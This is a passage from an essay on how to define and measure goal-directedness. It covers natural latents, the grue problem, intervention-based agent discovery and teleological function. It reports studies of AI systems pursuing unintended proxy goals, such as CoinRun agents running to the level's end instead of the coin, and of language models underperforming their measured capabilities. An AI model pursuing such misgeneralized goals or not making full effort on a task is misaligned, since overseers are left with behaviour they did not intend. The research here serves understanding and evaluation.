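Suppose the mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time and gets a reward of 1 for finding it. If it goes the wrong way because its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time, it is doing as well as it can, and its score is $(0.8-0.5)/(0.8-0.5)=1$. If its sense of smell is perfect, its score is $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$. MEG is 0.19 in both cases. The new measure distinguishes the two cases even though the success rate is the same, but using it requires separate evidence of what the mouse is capable of. When nothing the mouse can do affects the reward, as in the grid without cheese, the numerator and denominator are both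 0 and the score is undefined.

Everitt and colleagues estimated capabilities by testing parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block any number of times with a tool that made random errors. The researchers also asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Most models they tested in spring 2025 did worse than their estimated capabilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, which would mean full use of their capabilities.

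The only admissible reward here is the task in the prompt. A low score shows that a model isn't making a full effort on that task, but doesn't show whether it is pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in a grid, and compared its moves with the shortest route. The model did worse in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The result was therefore invariant, in a modest but real sense, to arbitrary choices about how to lay out the grid.

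They then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key, though some of these would have done so by chance. But in another grid with two equally short routes, the model picked up a useless key lying on one of them in 67% of runs, where a model with no preference between the routes should do so in about half.

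Arghal and colleagues admitted only a reward for reaching the goal square, so they counted the detours as errors and described the key as a distractor. If they had also admitted a reward for holding the key, some of the same moves would have counted as successful pursuit of a second goal. The first description seems more natural because the prompt asked only for the goal square, but an observer who saw only the moves would not know what the researchers wanted. Arghal and colleagues also looked for the goal in the model's internal activity, because they considered behaviour alone insufficient.

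### Choosing the class by its score

One possible way to choose between the classes is to compare their scores. For the cheese-seeking mouse, the cheese variable gives 0.69 and the final side gives 0, so both experimenters should agree that the cheese variable better predicts this mouse's behaviour. This is a real finding, because it shows that the mouse does not favour the left.

The problem comes from choosing the variable after seeing how the mouse behaves. The cheese-seeker and the cheese-avoider each score 0.69 on whether the mouse gets the cheese, and the other two deterministic mice each score 0.69 on which end it reaches. If we always pick the variable with the higher score, every deterministic mouse counts as having a goal, as it did with the trivial reward. Allowing both variables together has the same result.

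Averaging over goals, as Orseau and colleagues do, helps only a little. Suppose all the candidate mice are perfectly competent and we watch a cheese-seeker for $n$ runs, with the cheese at one end in some runs and at the other end in the rest. The class with just the cheese variable contains two relevant goals, getting cheese and avoiding it, so it gives the observed behaviour a probability of one half. The class with both variables has four possible policies and gives it a probability of one quarter. The narrower class is therefore favoured by a factor of two, however large $n$ is. A class that can't express the behaviour at all, such as preferences between left and right, is soon ruled out. More runs can therefore eliminate classes that are too narrow, but they barely count against one that is too wide. The reason for choosing particular variables before watching the mouse has to come from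 outside the calculation, either from the environment or from whoever set the task.

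## Theorems on concepts that observers share, and objections to them

The environment may supply a reason for choosing some variables over others. Philosophers have discussed a similar idea about properties. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but anyone who expects emeralds first examined after that date to be grue expects them to be blue.

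"Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that whether a definition needs a date depends on the words we start with. If "bleen" is defined like "grue" with the colours swapped, someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define "green". Measures of simplicity depend on the choice of programming language in the same way.

David Lewis answered in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language we speak. Sharing a natural property guarantees real resemblance, unlike sharing grueness. Lewis used this to limit which beliefs and desires we may attribute to a person. Many combinations fit the person's behaviour equally well, and he held that we should prefer those with natural contents. For example, we should say that someone wants a long life, rather than that they want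 a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

Lewis's proposal limits admissible goals, and that limit is as objective as naturalness is. But Lewis gave no way to measure naturalness, so two people who disagree about whether a property is natural cannot settle the disagreement by calculation.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a more mathematical version of the idea. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) divides his natural abstraction hypothesis into two claims. The first is that many different minds and machines learn similar abstractions, which are summaries of a complicated system that leave out most of the detail. The second is that these abstractions depend only on redundant information, which many parts of a system carry.

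For example, observers can estimate a turning gear's speed of rotation from any small patch of it, but they cannot work out the velocity of one atom from a patch on the other side. The hypothesis therefore predicts that they will have a concept of the gear's speed but not of that atom's velocity.

The main reason to expect this is that influences pass through many steps, and noise destroys most of the detail on the way. A mouse fleeing a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but it can ignore how each hair moves because that affects nothing the mouse could predict.

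### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove two theorems about when observers can translate each other's concepts. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two theories can make all the same predictions and still describe the world in completely different terms.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains these parts with a latent variable, which they infer instead of observing directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

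A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between the two parts if they are independent once its value is known:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda).$$

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls. If we know the bias, seeing the first set doesn't help us predict the second any better.

A latent $\Lambda$ is *redundant* if each part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. In a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches as long as every patch shows some of the paint.

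A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, each containing a great many molecules. Temperature is redundant because we can estimate it very precisely from either chunk alone. It also mediates because collisions between molecules are chaotic, so once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from those of the other.

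Other descriptions of the gas meet only one of the conditions. A complete list of the molecules' positions and velocities mediates, but nobody could recover it from one chunk. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees can be recovered from either chunk, so it is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because someone who knew only that could still learn more about one chunk's temperature by measuring the other.

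### The two theorems

The first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant. Once we fix $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda'$. A variable that is independent of itself can have only one value, so $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

If Alice's latent and Bob's latent are both natural, each therefore determines the other. They can differ only in their labels.

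The second theorem is that, if both observers use latents that mediate, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally use $X_2$, so her latent must also be a function of $X_2$ and is therefore redundant.

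Both theorems hold approximately when the two conditions are slightly violated. If mediation fails by $\varepsilon_m$ bits and redundancy by at most $\varepsilon_r$ bits, then knowing the mediator leaves at most $\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_r$ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell apply this bound to a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The majority outcome is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually agree on it. The redundancy error is about 0.058 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

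### A class of rewards that observers would share

Now suppose that Alice and Bob admit only rewards that depend on a natural latent. Let $g$ be the relabelling that turns Alice's latent into Bob's, so that $\Lambda_B=g(\Lambda_A)$. For every reward $R$ that Alice admits, Bob admits the reward

$$R'(\lambda)=R\big(g^{-1}(\lambda)\big),$$

which has the same value as $R$ in every outcome. Each policy therefore has the same expected reward under both. Alice and Bob agree about which policies are optimal for some admissible reward, and a measure such as MEG gives them the same score. Goal-directedness would then be invariant across all frames that meet the theorem's conditions.

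This is an inference from the theorems. Wentworth and Lorell write about translating concepts and don't apply their results to rewards. The inference also needs a slightly stronger assumption than theirs, because the relabelling holds only for outcomes that Alice and Bob both consider possible. To compare policies, they have to agree about what would happen under all of them, not only about what the system actually does.

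The restriction to natural latents also matters. If Bob uses a mediator that isn't natural, such as the complete list of molecules, he can still write down every reward that Alice can, but also many that she can't, such as a reward for putting a particular molecule in a particular corner.

The restricted class is still very wide, because any function of a natural latent is admissible. Jenner and colleagues say the mathematics defines all the redundant information at once, without dividing it into separate concepts. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two. Wentworth expects observers to use a small set of separate concepts rather than these mixtures, but Jenner and colleagues note that no theorem supports this.

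The theorems therefore don't rule out Goodman's and Lewis's examples. The colour of an emerald and the date of its first examination can both leave plenty of evidence, and "grue" is a function of the two. A person's age at death and day of birth appear in many documents, so the peculiar desire about Mondays can also be a function of redundant information. The theorems limit what information a reward may depend on, but Lewis also wanted to limit how the reward may depend on it.

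Jenner and colleagues also point out that two variables can contain the same information, and so be equivalent "up to relabelling", even though nobody can compute one from the other in practice, as happens with some functions in cryptography. Alice and Bob could then have the same class of rewards without being able to tell that they do. They would also disagree about which rewards are simple, so a penalty on complicated rewards would not give them a solution to the "grue" problem that both could accept.

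### Dividing the world into parts

The theorems assume that observers divide the world into the same parts. Jenner and colleagues think this assumption hides an important choice. They imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so this information is redundant. But a physicist might describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass shows which side they are on, so the information is no longer redundant.

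For example, if two positions have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.99, they share about 2.8 bits of information. Their sum and difference are independent, so they share none.

Wentworth replied that physical causes act locally, which gives observers a strong reason to prefer some divisions. It makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, since nothing in an observer's experience mixes them. Observers may describe each patch however they like, because changing the description of a single patch doesn't affect which information is shared between patches. The critics were only partly convinced, and said that physicists can reasonably describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, although this mixes all of them. They also pointed out that a series of local changes to overlapping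 patches can add up to a change that involves every patch.

Wentworth's reply is a good reason to reject scrambled variables, but it leaves open which local parts observers should compare. In the corridor, that choice is enough to change the answer. Suppose observers expect many kinds of mice, so that all combinations of cheese position and move are possible, and a mouse that gets the cheese always eats it. The table gives the natural latent for three pairs of local parts.

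| Parts compared | Natural latent | Rewards this admits |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse's stomach and the food left in the corridor | Whether the mouse got the cheese | The cheese reward |
| Footprints in the left half and in the right half | Which end the mouse reached | The left-end reward |
| Films of the whole run from a camera at each end, showing only that end | Where the cheese was and which end the mouse reached | Both of these, and the trivial reward for every deterministic policy |

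In each row, either part determines the latent. In the last row, for example, there is only one piece of cheese and one mouse, so if a camera doesn't see them at its end, they were at the other end. All three latents are exactly natural, and they correspond to the three sets of variables that gave the cheese-seeker and the always-left mouse different scores.

One could admit a reward if it depends on a natural latent for *any* pair of local parts. All observers would then share the same class of rewards, but it would include the class in the last row, so every deterministic mouse would count as having a goal. If observers instead choose one pair, they exclude the trivial reward in the first two rows, but which mouse has a goal then depends on whether they choose stomachs or footprints.

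The limit does better in larger and noisier environments. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. If the twitches leave no lasting trace, no two separate parts of the world later carry information about them, so a reward for the exact sequence of twitches is inadmissible. But if someone films the robot and keeps two copies, the sequence becomes redundant and the reward admissible. Installing a counter on the wall had a similar result under Kosoy's restriction.

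### Noise and imperfect agreement

Exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if some quantity is exactly the same in both parts and the parts are otherwise independent. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier account of the theory, says it is an open question which environments and agents produce many natural latents.

Even a little noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers a fair coin flip that Alice sees directly. Bob sees the same result, except that with a small probability he sees a random one instead.

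| Probability of replacement | Information that the two results share | Information that both can extract with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.955 bits | 0 |
| 10% | 0.714 bits | 0 |

Any noise makes every combination of results possible, so no informative function of Alice's results is certain to give the same answer as a function of Bob's.

The theory therefore has to rely on approximate natural latents, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how good these can be in one case. Two cameras film the same room, and their readings have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation $\rho$. Suppose a latent explains most of this correlation but leaves a correlation $r$ between the readings. Part of the latent is then impossible to recover from one camera, although the other camera would reveal more about it. For at least one of the cameras,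 this missing part is no smaller than

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}\ \text{bits}.$$

When the cameras almost agree ($\rho$ close to 1) and the latent explains all the correlation between them ($r=0$), the missing part is about half a bit. Allowing some unexplained correlation shrinks the missing part, but for such cameras the larger of the two errors can't fall below about 0.21 bits.

Half a bit remains however good the cameras are, and the biased die helps to explain why. If Alice and Bob each roll it a million times, Bob's rolls double Alice's data, which halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. This gives her half a bit whether they each roll it a million times or a thousand.

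This error is harmless for most goals. An error of half a bit affects the last digit of a thermometer reading, and a reward for keeping a room near 20 degrees hardly depends on that digit. The error would matter more if the reward changed abruptly at an exact temperature.

A more serious difficulty arises when observers agree only approximately about predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the channel copies its input, but allows a probability of about $2^{-50}$ that the output is unrelated, while Bob is almost sure that the output is unrelated and gives copying the same small probability. Only about 50 bits of evidence separate their views, which is very little for a system of this size. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and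 Bob's is empty, and both are natural to within about a billionth of a bit.

A limit based on natural latents would let Alice admit rewards that depend on the message but would let Bob admit none. The essay suggests instead using a latent that the observers construct by resampling each variable given the others. In this example, Alice and Bob would then disagree by only about 100 bits about what each value of the latent implies about the channel. The general guarantee is weaker and gets worse as the number of variables grows.

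The example is less worrying than the million bits make it seem, because Alice and Bob expect opposite things. If the channel always works in the same way, one transmission would show both of them who is right. Observers who share plenty of evidence should rarely disagree like this, but those who share little might.

### Observers with different senses and goals

In a published exchange, the researcher Martín Soto asked Wentworth whether natural abstractions depend on an observer's goals. For example, pressure is a useful concept for people who care how a gas behaves as a whole, but it seems useless to someone who cares where one particular molecule is.

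Wentworth answered that pressure, temperature and volume are still the right summary of a gas for an observer who wants to track a single molecule. Unless the observer can measure the gas with extraordinary precision, chaos makes it impossible to predict where the molecule will be much later any better than those three quantities allow.

This answer makes the concepts depend less on an observer's goals but more on its senses. Soto concluded that an observer with different sensors might have different natural abstractions. Wentworth agreed, but added that sufficiently capable observers can overcome this limitation. For example, people can't see infrared light, but they have built cameras that detect it. Pursuing many goals requires learning things before knowing what they will be useful for, so Wentworth expects such observers to be able to learn almost any natural abstraction when they need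 it.

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* objects that systems agree on concepts mainly because the systems are similar. In its main example, two systems play a game on a board of 36 black or white squares. One gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. The other gets a point for each white square around the edge and each black square in the middle. Both see the whole board, can change any square, and must use a short program. The first will probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle", even though only their goals differ.

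In reply to the essay, Wentworth wrote that a lack of convergence between systems with different goals would count against the hypothesis, provided that their goals and environment require fairly general abilities. This game doesn't require such abilities. One commenter noted that if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves.

The game is a stronger objection to a limit on rewards than to the hypothesis. The squares start random and independent, so no part of the board carries information about any other part, and the only natural latent is empty. A limit based on that latent would exclude both systems' rewards, even though both systems could get a perfect score. An observer could instead base the limit on boards from finished games, but those boards reflect the goals that the limit was supposed to help identify.

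*Abstractions are not Natural* comes close to proposing such a limit when it suggests trying to prove that no system can maximise a utility function better than chance unless the function uses the environment's natural concepts. Such a theorem would be a strong reason for the limit, because no competent system could have an inadmissible goal. The claim is plausible for a gas, where an agent with ordinary instruments can't steer a single molecule to a chosen place. But the game on the board is a counterexample if "natural" means "depends on a natural latent", so the theorem would need another definition of "natural" or would have to exclude environments that are so easy to control.

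### When different goals favour the same information

The essay *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* asks when agents with different goals would choose to keep the same information. An agent sees the state of the environment, reduces it to one of a limited number of signals, and chooses an action based only on that signal. States that are reduced to the same signal form a group, and these groups serve as the agent's concepts.

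Without further assumptions, any way of sorting the states into groups is best for some utility function. For example, the function can give the agent a reward of 1 for naming the group that the current state belongs to. This function is much like the trivial reward, except that it is built from a set of concepts instead of a policy.

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that agents with all possible utility functions will agree that one source of information is at least as useful as another if and only if the second is a degraded copy of the first. So if two different ways of sorting states use the same number of groups and leave none empty, some utility functions will favour one and some will favour the other.

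Agents can agree about more if they share a world in which actions lead to outcomes and utility depends only on the outcomes. In one of the essay's examples, the state consists of two unrelated features, one with four possible values and one with five. An agent gets the outcome it wants by choosing an action that matches either feature, but matching the four-valued feature fails 1% of the time.

| Number of signals the agent can use | Success from tracking the four-valued feature | Success from tracking the five-valued feature |
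|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% |

All agents with four signals should track the first feature, whichever outcome they want. All agents with five should track the second, which contains no information about the first. In this environment, agents with the same number of signals therefore agree completely, but the two groups do not agree with each other at all.

The example is artificial, as the essay says, and it is unclear how often real environments resemble it. Still, it rules out a general argument that more capable observers must keep the concepts of less capable ones and add to them. Wentworth's partial answer is that observers can use a concept without storing all the information it contains. For example, people could infer that something made trees of the same species alike long before anyone had read a tree's DNA. But the essay has no model of how far this helps.

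If capacity matters in this way, the natural variables for a mouse might differ from those for the person studying it. Both choices would be determinate and explained by the environment, but the person would still have to decide whose capacity to use.

### The pointers problem

So far the limit has concerned observers' concepts, but a system's goals may depend on its own concepts. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own models of the world. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy. They care about people they will never meet, and about trees and cars more than the molecules in them. These things are not sensations, and few people know enough physics to describe them in terms of particles.

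The problem is to identify which things in the world, if any, such variables correspond to. "Tree" is an easy case because trees are a repeating pattern. Even an alien with very different concepts could notice that examining one tree provides information about others. A natural latent would be a good candidate for what "tree" refers to, and Alice could then translate Bob's goal about trees.

Other goals have no such translation. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, and isn't satisfied by merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the environment corresponds to the variable for their happiness, and no other observer needs that variable to predict anything in the environment except the person's own behaviour.

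Limits on admissible rewards could also exclude rewards that depend on real things. A commenter in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't come close to determining. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, though no evidence will ever reveal it. The friend's happiness need not be redundant across anything that the person or an observer can see, so a reward that depends on it could be inadmissible.

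Lewis's use of naturalness was more flexible here, because it favoured natural contents without forbidding others. An observer could attribute a belief in ghosts to someone whose upbringing explained it, which a strict limit to natural latents would rule out. An observer who applied that limit to someone who leaves food on graves to please the dead might report a goal of having food on graves. That goal would predict the person's behaviour well, but the prediction would fail if somebody convinced them that the dead prefer music.

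## Whether the designer's choice of variables settles which goals count

If the environment leaves several sets of variables open, somebody has to choose among them. The designer is an obvious candidate, but "designer" can mean either the system's builder or its modeller. The builder made, bred or trained the system, usually with some task in mind, so the builder's variables may have helped to shape it. The modeller studies the finished system and decides which variables go into the measurement, and these need have no connection with the system. In the corridor, the experimenter who recorded the cheese was only a modeller, since the mouse would have run the same way if nobody had recorded anything.

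### Changing what actions lead to

Modellers can intervene on a system as well as observe it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

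$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30.

The model's object-level variables record which way the mouse chose in a single run, where it ended up, and whether it got the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how the object-level variable depends on its causes over many runs. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese usually is. The experimenters change one mechanism, give the mouse enough runs to learn about the change, and see whether its decision rule changes as well.

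If the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, going left gives a 0.70 chance of getting it, and a mouse that wants cheese switches sides. It also switches if they alter the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. To find out whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, they cut the link between position and cheese, for instance by handing out cheese at random. A mouse that only wants cheese then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, its decision rule should stop responding to any changes. If it still responds, the changes were influencing the mouse in some way unrelated to what its choice would achieve.

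Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals among the listed variables, given some demanding assumptions. For example, agents must always respond optimally, and experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

### Whether experiments narrow the choice of variables

The procedure needs a starting list of variables. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this list, which they, and later Abel and colleagues, call a frame. They illustrate the dependence with three modellers who study the making of a thermometer.

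| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness of the reading | Blueprint | Correctness of the reading |
| Thermometer, correctness of the reading | Thermometer | Correctness of the reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These answers differ but don't conflict. The third modeller correctly concludes that the designer wanted a particular kind of thermometer, and the first explains why. In general, if a model leaves out the real goal, the procedure labels the goal's immediate causes as goals instead, so a longer list of variables can correct a shorter one.

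Experiments can also show that a listed variable is *not* the goal, and they do this better than a score computed from behaviour in one environment. The always-left mouse got the maximum MEG score when the variable was which end it reached. If the experimenter then crosses the passages so that a left turn leads to the right end, a mouse that wants the left end will learn to turn right, but one with a habit of turning left will not. The same method can separate cheese from relief of hunger, which had equal scores in the corridor. The experimenter can replace the cheese with something that tastes the same but doesn't nourish, and see whether the mouse loses interest.

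The trivial reward fails because no experiment can test whether it is the mouse's goal. A test would need a variable for "the mouse did what its policy prescribes" and a way to change how that variable depends on the mouse's move, but the dependence holds by definition. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables that they know how to measure and alter, and that are logically independent of one another, which excludes this one. By contrast, someone can rewire a counter on the wall that records left turns. If the mouse then changes its turns to keep the count rising, we can reasonably say that the count is its goal.

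Interventions can also settle disputes between modellers who agree on the variables. One proposal for a safer content recommender was to have it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this removes the incentive depends on where the user model comes from. If the company fits the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The recommender would then be adapting to how it can influence people. Two engineers could draw the same diagram of the system and disagree about whether it adapts in this way, and an experiment would show which of them is right.

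Experiments can't show that a list of variables is complete or at the right level of detail. Many reinforcement learning systems contain an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. With detailed variables, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, an actor whose goal is to follow the critic's advice and a critic whose goal is to give accurate advice. With coarser variables, it finds one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. Under their procedure, a system's goals therefore depend on the choice of variables but are determinate once that choice is made, and experiments can discredit some choices.

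Modellers who keep adding variables may still disagree about the goal. As they add later consequences, the goal label moves from the cheese to the relief of hunger, and stops where the mouse no longer adapts. Where it stops depends on how long they wait. If eating stopped leading to more descendants, no mouse would respond, but over many generations natural selection would produce mice that behaved differently. Whether that counts as adaptation depends on whether the system is the mouse or the mouse together with the process that made it.

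### What a system was made for

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test of adaptation. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its creation process together pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Once training ends, the policy is fixed, and only retraining would adapt it to new consequences. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

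Philosophers have a well-developed argument for consulting the builder. The purpose for which someone made a thing, or the effect that led to its selection, is a historical fact that no later observer can change. Wright defined a thing's function as the effect that explains why it is there, and he meant this definition to cover both organs and artefacts. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because manufacturers put them there to remove water.

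The definition is too broad, as Wright later conceded. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and persists because it does, but nobody would call letting the current through the grip's function. The philosophers Ruth Garrett Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by requiring a history of selection. On Neander's definition, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of its type did that caused natural selection to favour them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that others extend this to learning, so that a habit can have the function of producing the effect that reinforced it. Training a network by reward would presumably count as a history of selection too.

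Accounts based on history can explain failure. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the ability to explain error as an advantage of these theories over their rivals. The advantage is considerable here because no amount of behaviour could distinguish a competent cheese-lover from a perfectly incompetent cheese-hater. If the mouse's ancestors survived because they found cheese, we can classify it as a cheese-lover without assuming anything about how rational mice are.

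It is less clear that history makes a goal independent of observers. Natural selection needs no observer, but an artefact's function comes from what somebody intended. The encyclopedia says that a computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because its designer *or user* intended this, and the two may disagree. On Searle's test, such functions are observer-relative, even if the observers have died. A trained network has both kinds of history, since a person chose the reward and an algorithm with no intentions strengthened whatever earned it.

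Someone also has to decide which part of the history counts. Some philosophers consider only recent selection, because penguins' flippers are not for flying even though selection once favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flight. A language model may learn first to predict text, then to solve coding problems, and then to refuse dangerous requests, and it is not obvious which stage should determine its function.

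### Identical systems with different histories

The best-known objection to a purely historical account is that it allows two physically identical systems to have different goals. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks to the man's house and greets his friends. But Swampman's parts were not selected for anything, so on a purely historical account he has no goals.

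Defenders of these accounts accept the result. They say they are investigating what desires and beliefs really are, as a chemist investigates water, not how people ordinarily use the words. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* agrees that, if so, the intuition about Swampman is more suspect than the theory. This is a fair defence of a theory of function, but it doesn't help anyone who has to deal with Swampman. His friends will predict his behaviour very well by assuming he wants what the man wanted, and learning about the lightning gives them no reason to stop. *Teleological Functionalism* makes the related objection that knowing what served one's ancestors isn't enough to know what one is doing now.

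This becomes a practical problem with trained networks, because they are easy to copy exactly and different designers can produce the same network.

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

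Suppose a second designer leaves the picture of the coin in place but writes a reward for reaching the spot where the coin always stands. Every training run gives the same reward as before, so training with the same random numbers produces an identical network, which would behave the same way in every possible level. But if the designer's reward determines the goal, the first network's goal is to get coins, which it does badly, and the second's is to reach the end, which it does well.

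What a network learns depends on other features of training besides the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the network's pursuit of it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a network trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), the coin stayed at the end of the training levels, but a different learning method let the network continue learning in new levels without any information about reward, and it learned to go for the coin.

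The goals that networks learn may not appear in the designer's description of the task. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The designer's variable, "yellow line", didn't specify whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, the network earned reward only for opening chests with keys, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When that ratio was reversed, it collected all the keys before opening the last chests. The language model tested by Arghal and colleagues similarly picked up a key it didn't need.

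The CoinRun network had more than one substitute goal. It consisted of an actor and a critic, and the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the actor also had the wall as its goal, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor's behaviour therefore fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", neither of which was part of the designer's reward.

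These conclusions came from changing the consequences of the network's actions, which is the modeller's method, and they required a wider class of rewards than the builder's. In a small maze, Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' method with one candidate reward for each accessible square. The method gave a policy that always went to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and gave one that got lost when it started from a new place a probability of 0.07. With only the designer's reward, both policies would simply have looked bad at the task. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to say which rewards to include and how to weight them.

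The designer's *ontology* includes more variables than the designer's reward. The program that runs CoinRun tracks the character's position and the walls as well as the coin, so its variables can express "move right", whereas the reward has too few variables to describe what the network learned. But the program also tracks every move, so a limit that allows all of its variables would admit the trivial reward and exclude nothing. To choose a set of variables between these two, someone has to look at what the system does when its circumstances change.

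### The task in the prompt

Language models add a further complication, because the person who writes the prompt also sets a task. Everitt and colleagues' score concerns only that task. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running each model 30 times on every task, with three, four and five blocks.

The researchers also set three tasks harder than the two-block tower. In the first, they gave the model the heights of all the blocks and asked it to divide them into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In the second, the model also had to build the towers, while each action had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one and each reply from the environment had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In the third, it had to do all this after measuring the blocks itself, with a typical error of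 10% of a block's height. A model that measures an 8 cm block and an 8.5 cm block once each will misjudge which is taller about a third of the time. If it measures each block nine times, that falls to about a tenth of the time.

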